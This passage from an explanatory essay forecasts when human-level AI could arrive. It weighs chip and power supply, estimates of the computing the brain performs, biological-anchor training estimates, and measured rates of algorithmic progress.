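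Computing power can grow faster than these volumes because each chip also improves. Epoch reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled. If Dettmers is right that chips have nearly stopped improving, growth in computing power would fall towards that of memory and packaging, perhaps 45–60% a year, a severe slowdown from 2.5-fold.

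Patel and his co-author doubt that factory capacity will limit AI for long. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could cover the last three years of that investment. Customers could therefore pay for much more capacity. But Epoch points out that new factories also need highly specialised workers, and that TSMC's total wafer capacity grew only about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023.

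AI chip production avoided this limit by taking a larger share of existing capacity, but that share can't grow forever. Patel and his co-author put Nvidia's share of TSMC's capacity at about 20% in 2025. If Nvidia's chip volume grew 60% a year, it would fill all of TSMC's 2025 capacity by early 2029, or all of its capacity by about 2031 if TSMC expanded 20% a year. AI chip production would reach the limit sooner because TSMC's older production lines can't make leading AI chips and other AI companies also need wafers. After that, chip volume could grow only as fast as factory capacity.

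Supply problems are already delaying some spending. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity.

### The time data takes to move

Adding chips doesn't always make a training run faster. The software processes the training data in batches and has to finish one batch before starting the next. Within each batch, it works through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips exchange results at every layer. Each exchange takes a minimum time, however many chips there are.

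Epoch estimates that each layer of a model takes at least about 400 microseconds to process a batch on a very large cluster of H100s, so a hypothetical model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.4 seconds per batch. A nine-month run could process at most about 59 million batches. If each batch contains 60 million tokens, the model would train on about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

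That is 20 times Epoch's forecast for 2030, so developers are unlikely to reach this limit first. Problems could start earlier, though. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch paper, runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on current hardware because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. A developer could still train at that scale, but would get less computing from each chip.

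Engineers can raise the limit with larger batches, fewer layers or faster connections. Epoch's estimate assumed groups of eight closely linked GPUs, but Nvidia's NVL72 racks already link 72.

Developers can draw on several regions' electricity for one training run, because the distance between data centres is a smaller problem than it seems. Light in optical fibre takes about 110 milliseconds to travel twice around an 11,000-kilometre loop of US data centres. Even with that delay after every batch, Epoch calculates that a 300-day run could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, given enough bandwidth.

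### When growth is likely to slow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, probably well within a decade. The estimate cites Epoch's study, so it isn't independent support for Epoch's forecast. It may also be too high. Epoch measures its 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4, and Grok 4 already took 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, which leaves a factor of 400. Another 10,000-fold increase from Grok 4 would require 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is above the top of Epoch's range for US electricity in 2030.

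That range runs from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Starting from Grok 4's level in spring 2026, the largest training run would have to grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year to reach even the bottom of the range by the end of 2030. It would have to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year to reach the central forecast, and 5.8 to reach the top.

Limited funding will probably slow growth before physical limits do. The 2027 spending forecasts, the planned data centres and Oracle's expected peak all suggest that physical computing will grow noticeably more slowly starting between 2028 and 2030. The slowdown could start in 2027 if investors refuse to fund the deficits. If AI starts earning a sizeable part of the world's $60 trillion in wages, companies could justify spending trillions a year, and rapid growth could last into the 2030s.

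In December 2025, Dettmers predicted that scaling would last one or two more years. One year was too short, since new capacity was still growing about 2.5-fold a year in autumn 2026. For two years to be right, that growth would have to slow sharply during 2027. His claim about chips matters more for the period after spending levels off. If chips keep giving better value, companies could then buy more computing each year with the same money. Otherwise, they would add the same amount every year, and much of it would eventually replace old chips.

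## Estimating how much computing human-level AI needs

A limited supply of chips will delay human-level AI only if that AI needs more chips than are available. Estimates of the computing it needs range from a single gaming computer to a data centre as large as any in the world, which is about ten million times as much. Most estimates start from the human brain, the only system known to do everything people can do.

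Two quantities need estimating: the speed needed to run a system, in FLOP per second, and the total FLOP needed to train it. The speed determines whether an AI worker is cheaper than a person, and the training total determines when a laboratory can make the first one. Training can take far more computing than running the finished system. Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that played about 5 million games of Go while it learned.

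### Counting synapses

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. His main method counts signals. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks an average neuron spikes between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each one, so the total is

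**10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second**

Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires takes about the same amount of computing again, even with fairly detailed models of a neuron. The amount needed for learning is more uncertain, though he thinks it plausibly fits in the same range. He leaves out slower chemical signals and other cell types because they probably add little to the total, even if they matter to how the brain works.

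Carlsmith checks this against machine vision. An efficient image-recognition program needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at the ten pictures a second that people can manage. If the program does a job that occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01–0.1% of the whole brain, and matching human quality would take 100 times the computing, then the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls these inputs "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. A similar calculation from the retina, using neural networks that predict its signals, gives a higher range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

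Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He is estimating how much computing would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. He compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. Counting its bricks tells you how many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

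The answer also depends on how closely a machine has to copy the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites 2008 estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that a brain simulation would need 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to model spiking neurons, 10²² to include the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ to include their chemistry. An AI doesn't have to copy any of these processes to do a person's job.

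### Dettmers's million-fold higher estimate

Five years before Carlsmith's estimate, Dettmers (2015) argued in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* that a single neuron works much like a small image-recognition network, because its branches process signals before they reach the cell body. He estimated 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain and called this a lower bound, since it left out gene regulation and much else. The fastest supercomputer of the time was 21 doublings short of that figure on a benchmark where slow data movement lowers the score. Machines would reach it in 2037, 2053 or 2078, depending on the doubling time, and he thought a date after 2100 might be roughly right.

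Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, went through Dettmers's calculation term by term in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021). Dettmers multiplies each neuron's synapses by its branches, as if every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. Byrnes would add the two numbers instead, because each synapse sits on one branch and the other branches need only a summary of what happens there. Dettmers also multiplies by 25 to cover combinations of recent moments, but a program could keep a running state and update it. Most synapses are also silent at any moment. Accounting for all this cuts the total by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes meant the result only to show that 10²¹ doesn't follow, not as his own estimate. In a December 2025 note, he said he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

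Dettmers attributes almost all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that holds most of the brain's neurons. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists largely to compensate for how slowly signals travel along nerves. If he is right, a machine with fast wires could do without most of the computing Dettmers counted.

Dettmers argues that it is naive to hope for better algorithms than the brain's, because evolution has optimised the brain for hundreds of millions of years and nobody can disprove the claim that something better exists. But evolution worked under limits that engineers don't have. The brain has to run on about 20 watts and, as one commenter on Byrnes's post points out, fit through a birth canal. Even if the brain does 10²¹ operations a second, that shows only that 10²¹ is enough, and fewer might also be enough.

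About five years after the essay, Dettmers went further on LessWrong, writing that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers". He thought two more orders of magnitude were realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking. He made an exception for quantum computers, which might bring AGI around 2035 to 2037 if error correction became efficient enough. He defined AGI as a system that doesn't make silly mistakes. If it only had to solve problems better than people on average, he said, his forecast would be close to that of a colleague who expected AGI much sooner.

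The hardware has since grown faster than he expected. The largest AI data centre in May 2026 had the computing power of 760,000 H100s, or about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second at 16-bit peak. That is 70% of his figure for the brain, 11 years before his earliest date. The comparison overstates the data centre's performance, because he used a much more demanding benchmark and much of the peak goes unused. Most of the growth came from buying more chips, and he expected slow networks to make very large clusters useless. If his estimate of the brain were exactly right, one human-level AI would need roughly one giant data centre, which would be extremely expensive but physically possible.

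### Could one gaming computer be enough?

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with a single high-end 2023 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He starts from Carlsmith's method but uses low-end values for several inputs, with 10¹⁴ synapses and about 1 FLOP per spike. He argues that the resulting estimate is still too high, because it measures the computing needed to simulate neurons rather than to run the algorithm they carry out. Similarly, a laptop takes thousands of times longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. He settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about what the card can do, as a conservative upper bound.

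Byrnes's case on memory is weaker. He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on the card. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That wouldn't fit on the card, and at 1,000 gigabytes a second, reading all of it once would take a tenth of a second. He kept his headline odds anyway, partly because people seem to use only a small share of their memories at any moment. Cannell thought the true requirement was closer to 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

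Byrnes is describing AI several years after someone discovers the right design. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says today's language models will never reach AGI, however much computing they use, and guesses that the new design will take "probably 5–25 years". If he is right, the world already has far more chips than AGI needs, and when AGI arrives depends on when somebody discovers the design. Someone could accept his hardware estimate and still expect AGI to take a fairly long time.

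### Landauer's limit and Cannell's argument

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. According to a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

**energy per bit erased = *k* × *T* × ln 2**

Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

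Carlsmith converts this into FLOP. If each operation erased only one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. With 8-bit numbers it could do about 10²¹, and with multipliers designed like today's, about 10¹⁹. Dettmers's lower bound would put the brain at the limit for 8-bit arithmetic, even before adding anything he left out. This is a reason to doubt his bound, but it doesn't disprove it, because the brain may not do anything resembling FLOP, and computers can in theory do long calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computing than these limits allow, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

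People disagree about how close the brain comes to this limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions to recover after each spike. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) replies that this compares the brain with an unrealistic machine. A synapse does something like a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, and the signals have to travel along wires. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best that is practical under those constraints. As evidence, he points out that chipmakers are approaching the limits of miniaturisation and the brain is still more efficient than their chips.

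If Cannell is right, an AI can't redesign its hardware to get a million times more thought per watt. That makes a vastly superhuman mind in a small box less likely and removes one route to a sudden jump in ability. But it doesn't hold back human-level AI, because a data centre can use much more power than a brain. Llama 3.1's training cluster used about 1.7 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other overheads. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, so on that estimate an artificial brain takes around 85 times the power of a real one. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 17 cents an hour.

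The same reasoning weakens the argument even for superhuman AI. A site with 1.1 gigawatts could run about 650,000 such brains on H100s, or 55 million if chips became as efficient as Cannell thinks brains are. Commenters on his post objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell accepted that energy isn't the binding constraint for early AGI, though he expects it to become a larger share of the cost.

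Dettmers and Cannell agree that chips are near their limits and that brains are extremely efficient, but Dettmers says AGI is impossible on ordinary computers, while Cannell expects it soon. Their main disagreement about hardware is how much computing the brain does, so that is a much better question for them to debate than whether Moore's law is dead.

### What the range means in chips and wages

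In 2021, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 6.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for AGI, according to a comment on Byrnes's reply to Dettmers. The middle half of their probability ran from 3.9 × 10¹⁵ to 4.1 × 10²⁰. A TPU v7 peaks at 2.3 × 10¹⁵, so reaching the lower figure would take two chips and the upper one about 178,000.

We can convert this to a cost using Byrnes's observation that eight A100s rented for under $10 an hour in early 2023. At their peak speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost about $4 an hour. If rents have followed the 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI found in chip price-performance, the price is now about $1. The last column shows how long the cost would take to reach $25 an hour, a rough figure for human labour, if price-performance improves by 40% a year from now on.

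| Estimate | FLOP/s | TPU v7 chips | Cost per hour | Years until $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | under 1 | $0.10 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | under 1 | $1 | 0 |
| Metaculus, lower quartile | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | $4 | 0 |
| Carlsmith, top of synapse range | 10¹⁷ | 43 | $100 | 4 |
| Metaculus, median | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 270 | $620 | 10 |
| Metaculus, upper quartile | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 178,000 | $410,000 | 29 |
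| Dettmers | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 467,000 | $1.1 million | 32 |

These prices are for chips running at peak speed. At 10% utilisation every cost would be ten times as high, which adds about seven years to the wait in the rows that aren't already cheap enough. Computing at Carlsmith's central estimate would still cost only $10 an hour. So hardware delays affordable AGI by decades if the requirement is near the top of the range, and not at all if it is near the bottom. Better algorithms would shorten the delay.

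Today's models are already near the bottom of the table. A large model with a trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second to generate 100 tokens a second, assuming two FLOP per active parameter. That is 0.4% of one TPU v7. Cannell estimates that people think at roughly 10 tokens a second, so the model produces text at ten times that rate with a hundredth of the computing Carlsmith estimates for a brain. It isn't a full substitute for a person, and a sceptic can argue that it is too small to be one.

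Memory is a bigger problem for this model than arithmetic. At one byte each, its trillion parameters fill a terabyte, and a TPU v7 holds 192 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six chips to hold them. Reading the 49 billion active parameters 100 times a second also takes 4.9 terabytes a second, two thirds of one chip's memory bandwidth. If AGI needed one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, it would fill more than 500 chips, even if one chip could do all its arithmetic.

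However, copies of an AI can share those chips, as users in a batch do. If 500 copies use the same parameters, that works out to about one chip per copy. Memory then determines the minimum number of chips for the whole operation rather than the cost of each copy. Sharing helps less if each copy has to learn on the job and store what it has learned separately.

### Biological anchors

The training requirement is even less certain than the running requirement. A person takes about 20 years to become an engineer, so learning the job takes about 20 times as much computing as doing it for a year. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computing as running it for a year. If running the AI takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the human ratio puts training at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less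 than GPT-4 took. A ratio of 300 million puts it at about 10³¹ FLOP, roughly 50 times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

Ajeya Cotra, who is now at METR, tried to cover this whole range in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She used several biological quantities as "anchors" for the training compute of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did:

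| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ |
| Neural network as large as the human genome | 10³³ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

She gave most weight to the neural-network anchors. They start with a model that takes about as much computing to run as a brain, then use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it has to learn from:

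**training compute = running speed × horizon × number of examples**

The horizon is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. In round numbers, a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a horizon of one second and 10¹⁴ examples, needs 10³⁰ FLOP to train. If it learns only from the results of tasks a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much computing. Critics object that language models learn something from every token, so the long horizons may not apply. This objection is good for the first stage of training but weaker for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the model may get one score for hours of work.

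Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use resources differently, so the amount a brain needs is weak evidence of when AI will work. A brain uses about 20 watts, for example, but nobody should have expected AGI when computers first used 20 watts. Earlier forecasters had predicted AGI by matching computers to brains, and their dates passed without it.

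The evidence since then supports Yudkowsky on the lifetime anchor. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much computing as a human lifetime, but the resulting model could not fully replace human workers. Cannell's prediction that AGI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4 has the same problem, since Grok 4 used 25 times more. Both figures could still be right for a better design, which is Yudkowsky's point. His objection also applies to Dettmers, who treats the brain's computing as something AI has to match. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who estimates only how much computing would probably be enough and warns that finding the software could be extremely hard.

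If the short-horizon anchor is right, training human-level AI needs about 2,000 times as much computing as Grok 4 used. Closing that gap would take just over three years if effective compute keeps growing 11.25-fold a year, or seven years if only algorithms improve. Under the long-horizon anchor, it would take nine years at the faster rate or almost 20 at the slower one. Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so better algorithms have already closed part of the gap.

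### The case for under 1% by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made one of the most detailed arguments for long timelines, and running cost is its weakest link. They asked whether AI and robots would be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
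|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
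| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. In a world that already has the algorithms and AI that learns quickly, companies would have a strong incentive to build chips and cut costs, and AI could help them. A forecaster who pictures the present world at each step will give numbers that are too low, and small errors compound over ten steps. If the first five steps were each 80% likely and the other five were unchanged, the total would be 12%.

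A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* raised the related problem that its 60% for algorithms seemed to include the many ways complicated projects fail in practice, but later steps lowered the probability further for algorithms being too slow or too expensive. If so, the estimate counts the same difficulty more than once. On whether AI could help, the two forecasters replied that an early AGI can't speed up construction of the computers needed to train it. They thought training might take 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³⁵ operations, close to Cotra's neural-network anchors. They allowed for help from weaker AI but didn't expect it to dramatically speed up the building of chip factories and power plants.

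The reply is right about the first AGI but less convincing about what comes later, because an AGI that costs $1,000 an hour could still be worth paying for to design cheaper chips or write more efficient software.

The cost step now looks too pessimistic. If price-performance grows 40% a year, $25 an hour will buy about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at peak by 2043. A little over half of the probability in the old Metaculus forecast lies below that figure. If only a tenth of the peak is usable, the share is just under half. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware is already cheap enough. A probability of around 50% is therefore easier to defend than 16%, and better algorithms would raise it.

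Yet raising the probability of cheap running costs to 50% would raise the total only from 0.4% to 1.25%, and certainty would raise it only to 2.5%. The rest of the pessimism comes from algorithms, robots, factories and politics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI do, and they expected "stunning advancements" in AI within 20 years. A forecast of AI that can do desk work could omit the robot step.

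## Measuring what better algorithms contribute

Human-level AI will need less computing with better methods than with today's, so a long timeline depends on how fast methods improve. The formula for effective compute uses a threefold yearly gain, which is one of many estimates. They range from almost nothing to 60-fold, partly because researchers are measuring different things.

### How researchers measure it

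The simplest method is to pick a test score and track the least training compute needed to reach it. If that was 10²³ FLOP in 2022 and 10²² in 2024, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. This method needs many models with similar scores and known training compute, but developers often keep their compute secret, and new models soon get nearly full marks on most tests.

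Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical model instead. They collected data on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each one predicted the next token in standard collections of text. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

**prediction error = *A* ÷ (*p* × *N*)^α + *B* ÷ (*q* × *D*)^β**

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The multipliers *p* and *q* start at 1 in a base year and grow at a steady rate, so *p* = 2 means that a model's parameters are as effective as twice as many were in the base year. *N* and *D* account for growth in model size and data, so the fit can separate that growth from better methods. Since training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *p* × *q*.

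By this method, the compute needed for a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues put the total gain between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, but they called this a naive extrapolation and warned that nothing in their data showed a gain that large. They also found that growth in compute explained 60–95% of the improvement in performance, and better algorithms explained the rest.

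Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with test scores. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using models that had taken several tests to link the easy tests to the hard ones. They then assumed that

**capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b***

where *b* reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they needed models of different sizes trained in the same way, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

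The estimate of 6 has a range of 1 to 50. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20. Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, which leaves more of the field's progress to be explained by algorithms. Each family has four models, so the estimate depends heavily on 12 models from one company.

### What can go wrong

Test scores can exaggerate progress, because developers increasingly train on material that resembles the tests. A new model may then match an older model's score with less compute but be less useful. Newer tests also measure skills such as using software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023. Measuring prediction error avoids some of these problems, but it misses most of what developers do after initial training on text, including teaching models to reason.

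The 2024 study's estimate could also be wrong because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most chips also had the best methods, some of the gains from those methods would be attributed to chips, and the study would underestimate algorithmic progress. If smaller laboratories had the better methods, the study would overestimate that progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill in which the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The article's author, who worked on the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

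"Algorithmic progress" may also be the wrong name, because Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. The distinction matters less for timelines than for explaining the past, since better data saves compute just as a better algorithm does. The article gives a best guess of tenfold per year for the overall gain, including training after the initial stage, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

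### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates describe how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that already exists. In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 by a weighted average.

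The individual lines ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, and a commenter thought this range suggested the method was unreliable. The commenter suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the result because their developers had used a lot of compute inefficiently. Without those models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The researcher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter still expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the next year, a much faster rate of catching up than 3 times a year.

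Catching up is easier than leading. A developer that is behind can train a new model on the answers of one that already has the ability, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the model it was distilled from and took 3% of the compute. A leading laboratory can use its own best model to write training data, but it has no better model to copy. A developer that is behind also knows that the goal is achievable, and may have read how someone else achieved it.

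To forecast when the first AGI will arrive, we need to know how much further the leading developers could get with the same compute and better methods. This is harder to measure than the catch-up rate, because a direct test would mean spending a fortune to train an enormous model with outdated methods and see how much compute it needed. The catch-up rate of 60 times a year matters more for how quickly other developers could build AGI after the first one does, so it doesn't belong in this forecast.

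Two models from the Qwen series show another complication. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older one and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed for a given score fell about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to use, so part of its advantage comes from moving computation from training to inference. That doesn't explain all of it, because the two models performed about equally even before they were trained to follow instructions or reason.

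### What a fixed ability costs

Prices are a second measure, and outsiders can check them without knowing how much compute went into training. The MIRI researcher found that the price per token for models with a given score fell about 82-fold a year on a weighted average, or 37-fold at the median. The price of getting a given benchmark result has fallen much more slowly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of 5 to 10-fold a year from one study and 13-fold from another.

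Newer models often write far more tokens per answer, which explains much of the disagreement. If the price per token falls 40-fold and the new model writes five times as many tokens, the cost per task falls only eightfold. Cost per task is a better measure than price per token for estimating when AI will be cheaper than a human worker.

Even that cost falls partly because chips get cheaper and competition forces sellers to cut their margins. The study that found 5 to 10 times a year also looked at open models alone, to limit the effect of competition. After it divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 3 times a year remained.

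*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this closely matches two other figures, the 2024 estimate from prediction error and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because the price study measured the cost of running models and the 2024 estimate was about training them.

### Gains that grow with scale

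An engineer can accept a rate of 3 times a year and still argue that much of it came from larger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained three kinds of small language model on the same text: an LSTM (a design that reads text one token at a time and was common before the transformer), a transformer with the features of early versions, and a modern transformer.

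They first tested individual improvements, such as newer ways of representing word order. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from each step between the LSTM and the modern transformer gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

Next they trained each design at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each one, the reducible error fell as a power of compute:

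| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

A larger exponent means that error falls faster as compute grows, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM depends on the target error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

We can use the exponents to work out how fast the gap widens. To match an early transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or about *C*^1.33. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as *C*^0.33, and roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023:

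| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The second row refers to the 2022 discovery that developers should increase model size and data equally as compute grows. They had been following a rule that put most extra compute into larger models. That mistake wastes more compute as models grow, so correcting it saves more at larger scales. The first two rows account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in the same time.

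This matters if hardware growth stops. If nobody had improved on the modern transformer but compute had kept growing about fourfold a year, someone who compared each year's model with an LSTM would conclude that algorithms were improving by about 63% a year, although a comparison with the previous year's transformer would show no improvement. If compute then stopped growing, the apparent 63% improvement would stop too. The 2024 study used data from years when compute was growing fast, so its trend can include larger gains from old ideas as well as gains from new ones.

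The two studies' estimates of the transformer's contribution also differ. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, with a range of 3 to 46, and accounted for about a fifth of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of their total to the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

Their total is uncertain because they extended the curves about 100,000-fold beyond the LSTM experiments. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so better settings might also narrow the gap. And they ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may be the largest source of gains.

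Their account also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost more to run. Epoch AI adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale.

But they may have underestimated the role of scale. They count using many expert sub-networks, as DeepSeek-V3 does, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimated this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it increases with compute.

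### Small models that match old large ones

Small models have improved a lot since the transformer arrived, and they would hardly have improved if nearly all progress depended on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch to that architecture accounts for none of this gain.

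Training time isn't quite the same as compute. Some software, such as FlashAttention, shortens training by keeping chips busier without reducing the arithmetic, and those gains can't continue once the chips are fully busy. Cunningham and colleagues say that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. Still, a 700-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the small effect of post-2017 changes in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Better data and training methods that they didn't test may explain the difference.

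Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that the improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on the output of larger models, some of the gain came from catching up with those models, which somebody first had to pay to train.

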